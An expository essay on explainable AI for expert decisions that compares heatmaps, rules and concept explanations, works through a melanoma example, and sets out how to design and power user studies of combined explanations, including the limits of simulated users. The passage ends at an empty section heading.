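# Combined and single-form explanations for human experts: what user studies of heatmaps, rules and concepts show

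## Heatmaps, rules and concepts, and the case for combining them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture such as an X-ray or a microscope slide and return a label with a score. The network computes the label using millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it chose that label by reading the weights. So researchers have built methods that produce different kinds of explanation. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions of the picture that most influenced the label. A rule-based explanation lists a few conditions under which the label is very likely to stay the same. A concept explanation scores properties that a specialist would recognise by name, such as "irregular border". Other systems write a sentence of free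 text or show similar past cases.

A system can explain a prediction with one of these forms alone or with a combined explanation, which shows several together. There is little direct evidence on whether a combined explanation helps experts more than the best single form. No published experiment seems to have scored experts' decisions with heatmaps alone, with rules alone and with both. Studies of other pairings are relevant, but how far their results apply here depends on what each form contains, which in turn depends on how software computes it.

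One hypothetical example can illustrate all the forms of explanation. A dermatologist photographs a mole, and a classifier labels the photograph "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. She has to decide whether to remove the mole and wants to know what the label is based on.

### Heatmaps: where

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave a recipe for heatmaps that works on a wide range of convolutional networks, the kind that passes a picture through successive layers of small pattern detectors. In the last of these layers, each detector *k* yields a coarse grid of numbers, its feature map *A^k*, with high values where its pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM starts from the network's score *y^c* for the class in question and computes a gradient for every cell of every grid: how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients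 over the *Z* cells of a grid gives one weight per detector:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The method then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because those cells probably belong to other classes. Finally, they stretch the grid to the size of the picture and overlay it in colour.

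Suppose two detectors matter for the mole, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell on the mole's lower left edge, they output 4 and 3, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and the cell appears in a warm color. In a cell on clear skin, they output 1 and 5, so the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5 and the cell stays blank. The dermatologist sees a warm patch over the lower left edge.

A heatmap shows the viewer roughly which part of an image influenced the network's output. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered a 16-pixel square of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. That square may contain a ragged border, a bluish tint, a hair and the end of a ruler, and the map does not separate them. Selvaraju and colleagues met the same limit with a picture of a cat. The map highlighted the animal but did not show why the network had chosen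 "tiger cat" over other cats. They addressed this with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the map by a finer-grained one to make the stripes visible, though the viewer still has to identify them as stripes.

Seeing which part of an image a model relied on can be enough to catch a bad model. The same team trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team rebalanced the set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. Similarly, if the heatmap for the mole photograph highlighted the ruler, the dermatologist would need no further explanation to see that the model was flawed.

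### Rules: under which conditions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) wrote *Anchors* to address a weakness in their earlier method, LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input, so that each word of a film review, for example, gets a positive or negative weight. A reader cannot tell which other inputs those weights apply to. The word "not" counted towards a positive verdict in one review but didn't in another.

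An anchor is a set of conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever happens to the rest of the input. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". Two numbers describe an anchor *A* for a model *f* and an input *x*, and both depend on a procedure *D* that generates altered versions *z* of the input, for instance by swapping words. Precision is the share of altered versions satisfying the rule for which the model keeps its prediction:

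$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big]$$

Coverage is the share of all altered versions that satisfy the rule in the first place:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that reach it, choose the one with the greatest coverage. Their search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most promising candidates and queries the model on fresh samples until it can determine with 95% confidence whether a candidate reaches the required precision. The resulting rule has no scores for individual features, which is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of scoring methods, treats anchors as a boundary case.

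If the dermatologist's system describes moles by readable properties, the search might return the rule "if the border is irregular and the shape is not symmetrical, then melanoma". The rule's precision is 0.97 if the classifier keeps its label for 970 of 1,000 altered descriptions that meet both conditions, and its coverage is 0.12 if 120 of 1,000 unrestricted alterations meet them. She learns that colour makes almost no difference to the label once the two conditions hold, which no heatmap could have shown her. She does not learn where the border is irregular. She also learns nothing about moles that fail the rule, because an anchor is a sufficient condition and the classifier may label other moles "melanoma" for different reasons.

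A rule about borders and symmetry assumes that some earlier step has turned pixels into those readable properties, which is a large assumption. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A condition in their rules means only that a certain patch is present. To test a candidate rule, they keep its patches and replace the rest with another picture. Their rule, or anchor, for "beagle" was a handful of patches on the dog, and the network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence in composites where the animal was under water or had a human body. Such an anchor looks much like a heatmap, since it is a set of regions without words, but it comes with a guarantee about precision.

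Anchors also have their own weaknesses. Near a decision boundary, almost any change flips the prediction, so the rule needs many conditions. In one example, the model gave a person a 0.57 chance of a high salary, and the anchor had nine conditions, including race, sex, age band and occupation, so it would apply to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues also consider it unlikely but possible that two anchors with opposite predictions fit the same case.

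In a user study comparing anchors, which are rules, with LIME, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course predicted a model's output on new cases and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation on an income dataset, students with anchors were right every time they made a prediction, while those with LIME were right 68.3% of the time. Students with anchors made predictions for only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% for LIME, and took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. After a second explanation on that dataset, they were no longer more precise (87.4% compared with 89.9% for LIME). The students with rules seem to have judged better when not to guess. However, participants were not making decisions in their own field, and the study did not combine rules with any other form of explanation.

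### Concepts: what, and rules written over them

A concept bottleneck model supplies the missing step from pixels to named properties. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the classifier into two functions. The first, *g*, maps the picture *x* to a list of concept scores, and the second, *f*, maps those scores to the label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The picture can affect the label only through the scores.

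Their medical test graded the severity of arthritis from 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy there. Two of the three ways of training it gave an average error of 0.418 on the grading scale, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where it got 20% to 24% wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck also lets users correct individual concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one score and let *f* recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two concept scores with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset's annotations rather than from a radiologist using the model, and the team notes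 that a firm claim about people working with such models would require human studies.

For the mole, the list might contain irregular border 0.91, several colours 0.84 and symmetrical shape 0.12. The dermatologist already thinks in these terms. The list alone doesn't show where on the mole each property appears or which ones were needed for the label. Several colours are present, for example, but the rule above doesn't require them.

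Koh and colleagues had to train on pictures that people had annotated concept by concept. Models trained on pairs of pictures and text now make it possible to build concept bottlenecks without such annotations, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). Doubts remain about what the concept scores mean. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heatmap-style methods to trace concepts back to the picture and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. If that held for the mole, "irregular border 0.91" could be based on pixels nowhere near the border. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes fixing this by adding a component that must predict each internal representation from its concept, which should discourage the representation from carrying other information.

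Once a system has concepts, it can have rules over them. FLUENT, the framework that Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, starts from rules that domain experts write beforehand. Each rule belongs to one class and combines concepts that must be present, concepts that must be absent, and alternatives. In their bee example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax, pollen on its hind legs, no fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs. One component predicts the label and separate components predict the concepts, each with an error rate that the team has measured. FLUENT then gives every rule *r* a weight:

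$$w(r,x) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell(r)) \sum_{c \,\models\, r}\ \prod_i \Pr(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\Pr(c_i)$$

The first factor is how often the classifier gives true members of the rule's class the label it gave here. The second is a sum over every combination of concepts that satisfies the rule. Each term multiplies how common the combination is by how often the predictor produces its current output when that combination is present. Dividing the rule's weight by the total weight of all rules gives its confidence.

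One rule for melanoma is "irregular border and not symmetrical". Suppose half of all moles have an irregular border and the predictor detects it in 90% of those. Half are asymmetrical, and the predictor gets 80% of those right. The classifier recognises 90% of melanomas. The rule's weight is then 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.162. A competing rule for harmless moles requires only a regular border. If the classifier mistakes 10% of harmless moles for melanoma and the border predictor wrongly reports 20% of regular borders as irregular, that rule's weight is 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.01. The confidence in the melanoma rule is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.01), or 0.94. This figure only compares the listed rules with each other, so it would be just as high if the mole had a disease that no rule covered.

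FLUENT also shows pictures. For each concept that should be present, it blacks out patches of the photograph one at a time and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the concept score most. For each concept that should be absent, it finds a similar reference image that contains the concept and highlights the concept there. The dermatologist would see her patient's mole with the border highlighted, next to another patient's mole that is symmetrical. Of the systems described here, FLUENT comes closest to showing a heatmap, concepts and a rule on a single screen.

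Its results suggest that such parts do not always fit together well. In tests with 12 pretrained networks and 600 bee photographs, the method selected the rule expected for the bee's group in 43.8% to 98.2% of cases, depending on the network. For every network, the label implied by the rule was right less often than the classifier's own label, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. The test probably makes the method look better than it is, because all 600 photographs were also in the pool the team used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and the concept annotations were based on the bee's group, with nobody checking what each photograph showed. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process, and they report no completed study with human users.

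### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation seems to a person, for instance how closely it matches the reasons an expert would give. If the classifier relied on the ruler in the photograph, a heatmap centred on the ruler is faithful but implausible. A textbook rule about borders would be a more plausible explanation for the same label, but it would not reflect what the classifier computed.

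Faithfulness and plausibility call for different checks. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 pictures, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the results with their heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was better than the rival methods but still low. To test whether the heatmaps resembled human attention, they compared them with records of where people had looked while answering questions about pictures, and found a correlation of 0.136. For rules, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats an anchor's precision as one measure of faithfulness. The second half of a concept bottleneck is faithful by construction, because *f* uses only the concept scores, but the faithfulness of the first half is open to doubt. FLUENT's rules are plausible by construction because experts wrote them, but its makers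 do not claim that the rules are faithful to the classifier.

Adding a plausible form of explanation to a faithful one makes the combined explanation more convincing but no more accurate.

### Two distinctions that the literature blurs

Combined explanations are usually called "multimodal", but the word has a second meaning. A multimodal explanation presents several explanation forms, while a multimodal model takes several kinds of input, such as a photograph and the patient's notes. Either can occur without the other. A model that takes photographs and notes may come with only a heatmap, and the mole classifier, which takes only photographs, could have all three forms. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) use the word in both senses, for the task of answering written questions about pictures and for the explanations of the answers.

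The other distinction is between form and display. The Grad-CAM values for the mole could appear as a coloured overlay, as a bar chart of the five strongest regions, or as the sentence "the lower left edge contributed most". All three display the same attribution, meaning the same scores for how much each part contributed. Replacing the overlay with a rule would give the reader different information. Converting a rule into scores also loses information. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) converts anchor rules into importance scores so that they can be set beside scoring methods. If *n_i* of *n* records satisfy the anchor's condition on feature *i*, that feature scores 1 − *n_i*/*n*, so a condition that few records meet scores high. These scores fit on a bar chart, but the chart no longer shows what the rule stated, which is that the conditions have to hold together.

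An experiment that compares a heatmap with a sentence describing it is testing two displays of the same information. If readers do better with both than with the heatmap alone, the benefit may come from repetition.

### The argument for combining

Park and colleagues made an early case that marking parts of an image and explaining in words complement each other. They collected two datasets in which people justified answers about pictures, and trained a system to write a justification and mark the supporting region. When the question was "Is the man leaning forward?", the system's sentence about riding a wave was correct but uninformative, while the marked region showed the surfer's posture immediately. When the question was "Is it cloudy?", the sentence about a clear blue sky explained the answer, which the few marked patches of sky did not.

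They then had people guess whether the system had answered correctly, given the picture, the right answer and an explanation. Half the answers were correct, so random guessing would score 50%. On the question-answering pictures, people scored 57.5% without an explanation, 61.5% with text alone and 70.0% with text and marked regions. On pictures of activities, the figures were 51.5%, 76.5% and 80.5%. This is weaker support for combining the two than it looks, because no group saw the marked regions alone, and the text-only explanations came from a different version of the system. That version also wrote worse sentences by the team's other measures, so better writing could account for the gain from adding regions. The text was also free-form, so the study doesn't test heatmaps combined with rules, and pictures of zoos and lawn mowers don't require professional expertise.

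In *Human-Centered Explanations*, Finzel (2024) draws on a three-year project on medical image classification to argue that a heatmap cannot show absence, since an image has the same number of pixels whether or not the object of interest is there. Heatmaps are also poor at showing relations. The stage of a colon cancer, for example, depends on how deep the tumour has grown, and therefore on which tissues touch. One of Finzel's example rules assigns a scan to stage pT3 if it contains tumour tissue that touches adipose (fatty) tissue. A heatmap could highlight both tissues without indicating that they touch.

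Her other case is pain recognition from video, for patients who cannot say that they are in pain. The software works with action units, which are small, standard facial movements such as lowering a brow. Pain and disgust share many action units, but the order and timing of the movements help distinguish the two. A rule can describe that order, while a heatmap of a single frame cannot. But a picture is quicker to take in than a sentence, so Finzel recommends using both.

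If Finzel is right, combining a heatmap with a rule should help more on some cases than on others, which can be tested. Task experts, meaning people qualified in the task being tested, such as pathologists reading slides, should decide more accurately with both than with either alone when a case depends on an absent feature or on a relation between regions. They should gain little when seeing the relevant location is enough. An equal gain on every kind of case would suggest another cause, perhaps simply that the experts received more explanation. Finzel does not claim to have shown any of this, and she lists the lack of evidence that explanations are useful to medical experts and novices as a research gap.

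### The argument against

Each added form of explanation takes time to read, and Finzel herself gives a reason to think experts may not need it. Experts quickly recognise patterns in their own field, and often only want to see that the model has picked up a structure they already know. She writes that highlighting or a short summary may be enough for this, with more detail reserved for novices and unclear cases. If so, experts given a combined explanation should spend longer on each case and decide no better than they would with the better of its parts, especially on routine cases. Clinicians' stated preference for several explanation types does not settle this, because people can want material that does not change their decisions.

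Forms can also contradict each other, sometimes without any error in either. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) traces one cause to sampling. When LIME removes a word from a text, it removes every occurrence, whereas Anchors treats each occurrence separately, so the two methods test the model on different altered texts. With FLUENT, the rule can imply a different class from the classifier's label. Grad-CAM might mark the lower left edge of the mole while the highlight for "irregular border" falls on the upper right, and the dermatologist could not tell whether to distrust the classifier, one of the explanations, or neither. Finzel likewise reports from her project that matching what a visualisation shows with what a verbal explanation conveys is not straightforward.

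I would not assume that conflict does harm.

Disagreement between the forms could equally work as a warning. When the forms disagree, the pessimistic prediction is that experts who see both will decide worse than experts who see only the better one, while the optimistic prediction is that they will reject more of the AI's wrong labels. An experiment can distinguish between these predictions only if it records which cases contain a conflict.

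The last objection is that a combined explanation offers more ways to persuade. Park and colleagues found that when their system gave a wrong answer, its explanations fitted that answer. For a picture it had mislabelled "vacuuming", it marked a vacuum-like object and wrote a matching sentence. They counted this as a merit because it shows that the explanation follows the prediction, but someone trying to spot the error sees two forms of explanation supporting the same wrong answer. Selvaraju and colleagues write that their own network's mistakes "seem justifiable" when viewed with Grad-CAM. Confidence scores can add to the persuasion. For one network in the bee test, Mirhaji and colleagues report an average rule confidence of 0.967, although the rule was right 85.8% of the time.

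The prediction is that experts who see a combined explanation will over-rely on the AI more than experts who see a single form, meaning they will accept more of its wrong labels. They may well accept more of its correct labels too, in which case the effect on their overall accuracy will depend on how often the AI in the study is right.

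## How to design a fair comparison of one form with several

The arguments for and against combining forms predict opposite effects on experts' decisions, and an experiment with four conditions can test them. The first condition gives no explanation, the second gives one form, such as a heatmap, the third gives another, such as a rule, and the fourth gives both. The AI's label should appear in all four, because otherwise the effect of the advice can't be separated from the effect of explaining it. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people did better on a task with AI help than on the unaided tasks before and after it, but those who saw only the AI's predictions did as well as those who also saw explanations. If the study had compared explanations only with unaided work, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the explanations.

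### Three claims from four numbers

Suppose readers are right in 70% of cases with no explanation, 73% with the heatmap, 74% with the rule and 75% with both. The benefit of showing both then depends on the baseline, at 5 percentage points over no explanation, 2 over the heatmap alone and 1 over the rule alone.

| Claim | Calculation | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms beat no explanation | 75 − 70 | +5 |
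| Both forms beat the better single form | 75 − 74 | +1 |
| The forms reinforce each other | 75 − 73 − 74 + 70 | −2 |

The last row is the interaction, which is both − A − B + none. The heatmap alone adds 3 points and the rule alone adds 4, so readers with both would reach 77% if the gains added up. They reach 75%, which is 2 points short. The two forms may overlap, for instance because both direct readers to the mole's ragged border, or readers may not have time to use both properly.

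The sign of the interaction doesn't determine whether a combination is useful. If each form alone lowered accuracy from 70% to 60%, and both together lowered it only to 65%, the interaction would be +15 points, but readers would still do best with no explanation.

Someone choosing what to put on a clinician's screen mainly needs to know whether the two forms together beat the better one alone, since that is the obvious alternative. Comparing the combination with the average of the single forms doesn't show this. If readers scored 66% with heatmaps, 76% with rules and 74% with both, the combination would beat the single-form average of 71% but still be worse than rules alone.

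Because nobody knows beforehand which form is better, the experimenter has to test the combination against A and B separately, and claim success only if it outperforms both. Each test can use the usual 5% significance threshold. Requiring both tests to succeed makes the experiment more likely to miss a real advantage. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting its difference, the chance that both succeed could be as low as 60%.

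*EXMOS* (2024) comes close to this comparison for a different task. Healthcare experts used explanations to improve a diabetes prediction model by changing its training data. One version of the system explained the data, another explained the model, and a third did both and worked best. No version lacked explanations, so the interaction between the two kinds is unknown. The version that explained the model showed feature importance together with decision rules, so the study can't separate the effects of those two forms. It also measured how much the experts improved the model, a task that may require different information from a decision about one patient.

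### What has to stay equal

A combined explanation normally contains more information than either of its parts. Experimenters can avoid this difference when they compare ways of displaying the same information. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, presented the same feature importance scores as highlighting, a bar chart and a full text. Experimenters cannot match the information in a heatmap and a rule this way.

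When researchers only want to know whether to show both forms, the extra information is part of what they should test. To find out why both helped, it is useful to add a fifth condition that pairs the heatmap with a sentence describing it. Readers in this condition get two displays and more to read, but no rule. If they do as well as readers given the heatmap and the rule, the rule's content probably wasn't responsible for the gain.

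Every condition should also use equally difficult cases, preferably the same ones, with the same right and wrong labels from the AI. The share of wrong labels can change which explanation appears better. Suppose readers with a single form accept 90% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, while readers with both forms accept 95% and 50%, and there are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong label means giving the right one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the combination raises accuracy from 87% to 90.5%. If the AI is right half the time and readers accept labels at the same rates as before, the combination lowers accuracy from 75% to 72.5%.

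A study should fix and state the share of wrong AI advice, and report results separately for correct and wrong advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of X-ray reading with 85 clinical participants, set the AI's accuracy at 70%. A higher accuracy might have been more realistic for some products, but it would have left fewer errors on which to measure over-reliance.

Participants need enough training to use each form, or the experiment will mostly measure how unfamiliar the forms are. Training can include worked cases and questions that check whether people understood the explanation. Excluding people who fail these questions after they have been assigned to conditions can bias the comparison. If a combined explanation were harder to understand, more people would fail in that condition, and those who remained would be unusually capable. Analysing the results both with and without those who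 failed would show whether excluding them changes the findings.

Incentives should reward correct decisions, because participants paid only for finishing have a reason to skip the second explanation. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), participants checked claims about non-disclosure agreements and responded to the AI's prediction before seeing the explanation. The study used delays, attention checks and feedback to keep them engaged. Asking for an initial decision shows whether the explanation changed anyone's mind, although people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Time limits make the study more like a busy clinic, but they put the longer explanation at a disadvantage.

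Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. A study with four conditions has six pairwise comparisons, so measuring accuracy, time and perceived usefulness gives the team 18 tests to choose from. If those tests were independent and no explanation had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 60%. The team should therefore preregister the main outcome, which of the three claims it will test, and the rules for excluding participants.

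### The same readers or different ones

In a between-participant study, each reader sees only one condition, and chance may put the better readers in one group. Differences in general skill largely cancel out in a within-participant study, where each reader sees all four conditions, but the effects of one condition may carry over to the next. A dermatologist who has spent 20 cases reading rules about borders may look for borders when she later gets only heatmaps. If she catches the AI in an obvious mistake early, she may distrust it in every later condition. She will also be more tired by the 80th case than at the first.

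Randomising the order keeps fatigue from always falling on the same condition. It deals less well with carry-over, which can be stronger in one order than the other. Seeing both forms first may teach someone how to read a heatmap, while seeing the heatmap first teaches nothing about rules. *Fool Me Once?* randomised the order for each participant and repeatedly told participants that each condition used a different AI. That should limit the transfer of trust, but participants can still remember a rule from an earlier condition.

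Experts shouldn't see the same case twice, since they may remember it. A common solution is to divide the cases into four sets and rotate them across the four conditions. One expert sees set 1 with heatmaps and set 2 with rules, another sees set 1 with rules and set 2 with both heatmaps and rules, and so on until every set has appeared in every condition. Case difficulty then affects all the conditions equally.

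Some studies combine between-subjects and within-subjects designs. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), each participant checked facts with one type of explanation, or none, but saw both correct and incorrect AI advice at high and low certainty. This avoids carry-over between explanation types and still lets researchers compare how each person responds to correct and incorrect advice.

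The analysis has to allow for the fact that some readers are better than others and some cases are harder than others. A mixed model does this with a separate term for each:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_A A+\beta_B B+\beta_{AB}AB+u_i+v_j$$

Here *p_ij* is the chance that reader *i* gets case *j* right, and *A* and *B* are each 1 when the corresponding form is shown and 0 otherwise. The random effects *u_i* and *v_j* treat the readers and cases as samples from larger populations. Without them, the analysis would count 20 answers from one dermatologist as if 20 dermatologists had each given one, and the result would look more certain than it is.

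The model's interaction, *β_AB*, is measured in log odds, which stretch differences near 100%, so the choice of scale can change the conclusion. If accuracy is 70% with no explanation, 80% with either form alone and 90% with both, the interaction is zero in percentage points but positive in log odds. Researchers should state in the preregistration which scale they will use to judge the interaction.

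### How many decisions it takes

Suppose the experimenter wants to tell 70% from 75% accuracy, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For independent decisions, the standard formula gives the number needed in each condition:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25}{(0.75-0.70)^2}\approx1{,}250$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. The numerator measures how much answers vary between right and wrong, and the denominator is the squared difference.

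Decisions by the same reader aren't independent, though. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, and a value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in correctness comes from differences between readers. With 20 cases per reader, each condition needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many decisions, or about 2,440. A between-participant study therefore needs 122 readers per condition, or 488 for all four conditions.

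Those numbers are for a 5-point difference. In the earlier example, the combination beat the better single form by only 1 point, 75% against 74%. Detecting that difference would take about 30,000 independent decisions per condition, or roughly 2,900 readers with 20 cases each. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many decisions per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because it involves the sampling error of four averages instead of two.

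A within-participant design needs far fewer readers. If each reader sees 20 different cases in each of four conditions, about 60 readers are enough to distinguish 70% accuracy from 75%, compared with 488 if each reader sees only one condition. However, each reader must judge 80 cases instead of 20. This calculation assumes that case difficulty balances out across conditions, that seeing one condition doesn't affect performance in the next, and that the explanation helps all readers about equally.

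Studies with three to fifteen experts fall far short of these numbers. If fifteen experts are divided among four conditions, each condition has at most four, and with 20 cases per expert the smallest improvement the study could reliably detect is from 70% to about 93%. If all fifteen complete every condition, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 10 points. With three experts completing every condition, it is about 20 points.

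A study with few experts can partly compensate by having each one read more cases. Fifteen experts could detect the 5-point difference by reading 80 cases per condition, or 320 each, probably over several sessions. Three experts would have to read almost 1,600 each, and the result might still apply only to them, because extra cases don't show how much other experts would benefit. A small study that finds no difference between one form and two is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. It should report the range of differences compatible with its data, which will often include both a useful gain and a harmful loss.

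*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found no power analysis in 111 of 126 quantitative user studies. One difficulty with a power analysis is that it requires guessing the effect size beforehand. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps somewhat by separating the gain people achieve with an explanation from the gain they could achieve by using the available information well. In its re-analysis of two text-judgement studies, better use of that information could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI prediction alone. A team that plans for an effect larger than the possible gain will recruit too few participants.

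Readers need enough detail to judge the study for themselves. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends reporting the number of participants in each group, how the team recruited and paid them, exactly what each group saw, and which statistical tests the team ran.

### CONVAD, a confounded comparison

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) presents CONVAD, a system that looks for manufacturing defects. It shows a heatmap of the suspicious area beside a ranked list of concepts such as "surface discontinuity". The paper compares CONVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, which both explain their predictions in free text. Of these two, only AnomalyGPT shows a heatmap.

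The 32 participants were graduate students and researchers, who didn't need expertise in industrial inspection. They gave 582 responses, saying each time whether the prediction looked correct and whether the explanation helped. When a participant found an explanation at least partly helpful, the team called it "effective" if the participant judged the prediction correctly and "misleading" if they misjudged it. CONVAD's explanations were effective in 73.5% of responses and misleading in 3.1%. The figures were 60.7% and 11.7% for Anomaly-OV, and 33.2% and 18.4% for AnomalyGPT.

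The study can't show that heatmaps and concepts work well together, because no participant saw CONVAD's heatmap alone or its concepts alone. The three systems also differ in their classifiers as well as their explanations, and participants mostly saw different images for each system, with only 7.7% reused. Some products have much more obvious defects than others, so the images could account for part of the gap.

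The team also kept each system's natural error rate, which affects the scores directly. If a participant believed every prediction and called every explanation helpful, a system that is wrong 5% of the time would score 95% effective and 5% misleading, and one that is wrong 20% of the time would score 80% and 20%, even though neither explanation had any effect. Stropeni and colleagues attribute the low misleading rate to the close link between CONVAD's concepts and its predictions. That may be right, but a lower error rate on the images shown would produce the same pattern.

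Similar shares of responses called the CONVAD and Anomaly-OV explanations at least partly helpful (84.2% and 81.7%, p = 0.36). The paper acknowledges both the missing heatmaps and the unmatched images. CONVAD would suit a fair test because it produces its heatmap and its concepts separately. A study could show the same images and predictions with neither, one or both.

### Can simulated users help choose what to test?

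Because experts are scarce, several teams have tried using software in their place. *ConSim* (2025) tests concept explanations on language models instead of human users, and presents the results as an approximation that can justify later human studies but not replace them.

The best evidence for this use comes from *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024). The simulated user was a small decision tree that learned from ten examples to do tasks such as predicting an AI's output. The researchers gave it feature attributions that differed in how many features they included and how stable they were between similar inputs. After trying 18 combinations of task, AI and simulated user, they selected four for a study in which real people made medical decisions about imaginary aliens.

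The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven appeared among the 156 people who passed the comprehension checks, and none was significantly reversed. Thirteen appeared among the top-scoring half of participants, but this subset favors the simulation because Nofshin and colleagues chose it by performance. With a median of ten people per condition, some of the missing differences may have been real but too small to detect. All the explanations were feature attributions, so the study doesn't show that simulated users can predict the effect of combining forms.

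*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested a combination by having 14 models that read text and images repeat the EXMOS task. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals did best with the combined version, next best with explanations of the data, and worst with explanations of the model. Six of the 14 models reproduced that order, which is a rank correlation of 1. Six others had a correlation of 0.5 and two had −0.5, where −1 would mean the reverse order. Only five models had a confidence interval entirely above zero.

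A correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence when there are only three conditions. It means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places in the ranking, and these could be the combined version and the best single version, which is the comparison that matters here. Random guessing would also give a positive correlation half the time.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulated ranking can be trusted. A simulated reader may misjudge accuracy in every condition and still rank the conditions correctly, provided its errors are similar across conditions. The ranking is certain to be correct only if the errors differ by less than the true gap in accuracy. For readers who score 74% with a rule and 75% with both forms, the errors must differ by less than 1 percentage point.

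Current stand-ins are unlikely to be that precise. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with published data on how often people rely on an AI's unfinished answer. The best stand-in was off by 22.5 percentage points on the rates and by 8.3 points on the differences between subject areas such as law and mathematics. Assuming no differences between subject areas would have been off by 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. However, Claude Opus 4.8, among the newest models that Kenny and colleagues tried, was one of the two with a negative correlation in the EXMOS test.

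Simulations may also show a benefit from a combination that doesn't help people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

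One possible reason is that the simulated person changes with the condition. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may answer as a serious athlete if the coach is technical and as someone less active if the coach is more general, so the experiment would compare two different men. Similarly, a model might play a more meticulous radiologist when given a detailed rule than when given a heatmap. To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things the experiment couldn't have changed, such as race, and check whether the answers differ between conditions.

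I would use simulated users to find confusing instructions or to narrow ten heatmap designs to two, where a mistake would do little harm, but not to decide whether a combined explanation works better than the better of its parts alone. Hullman and colleagues similarly consider unadjusted simulations useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. For confirmatory studies that include simulated answers, they describe collecting human answers as well and using them to correct the simulation's errors statistically. This can make an estimate more precise without adding participants, but the gain is small when the model predicts people's answers poorly.

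## How usefulness and trust are measured

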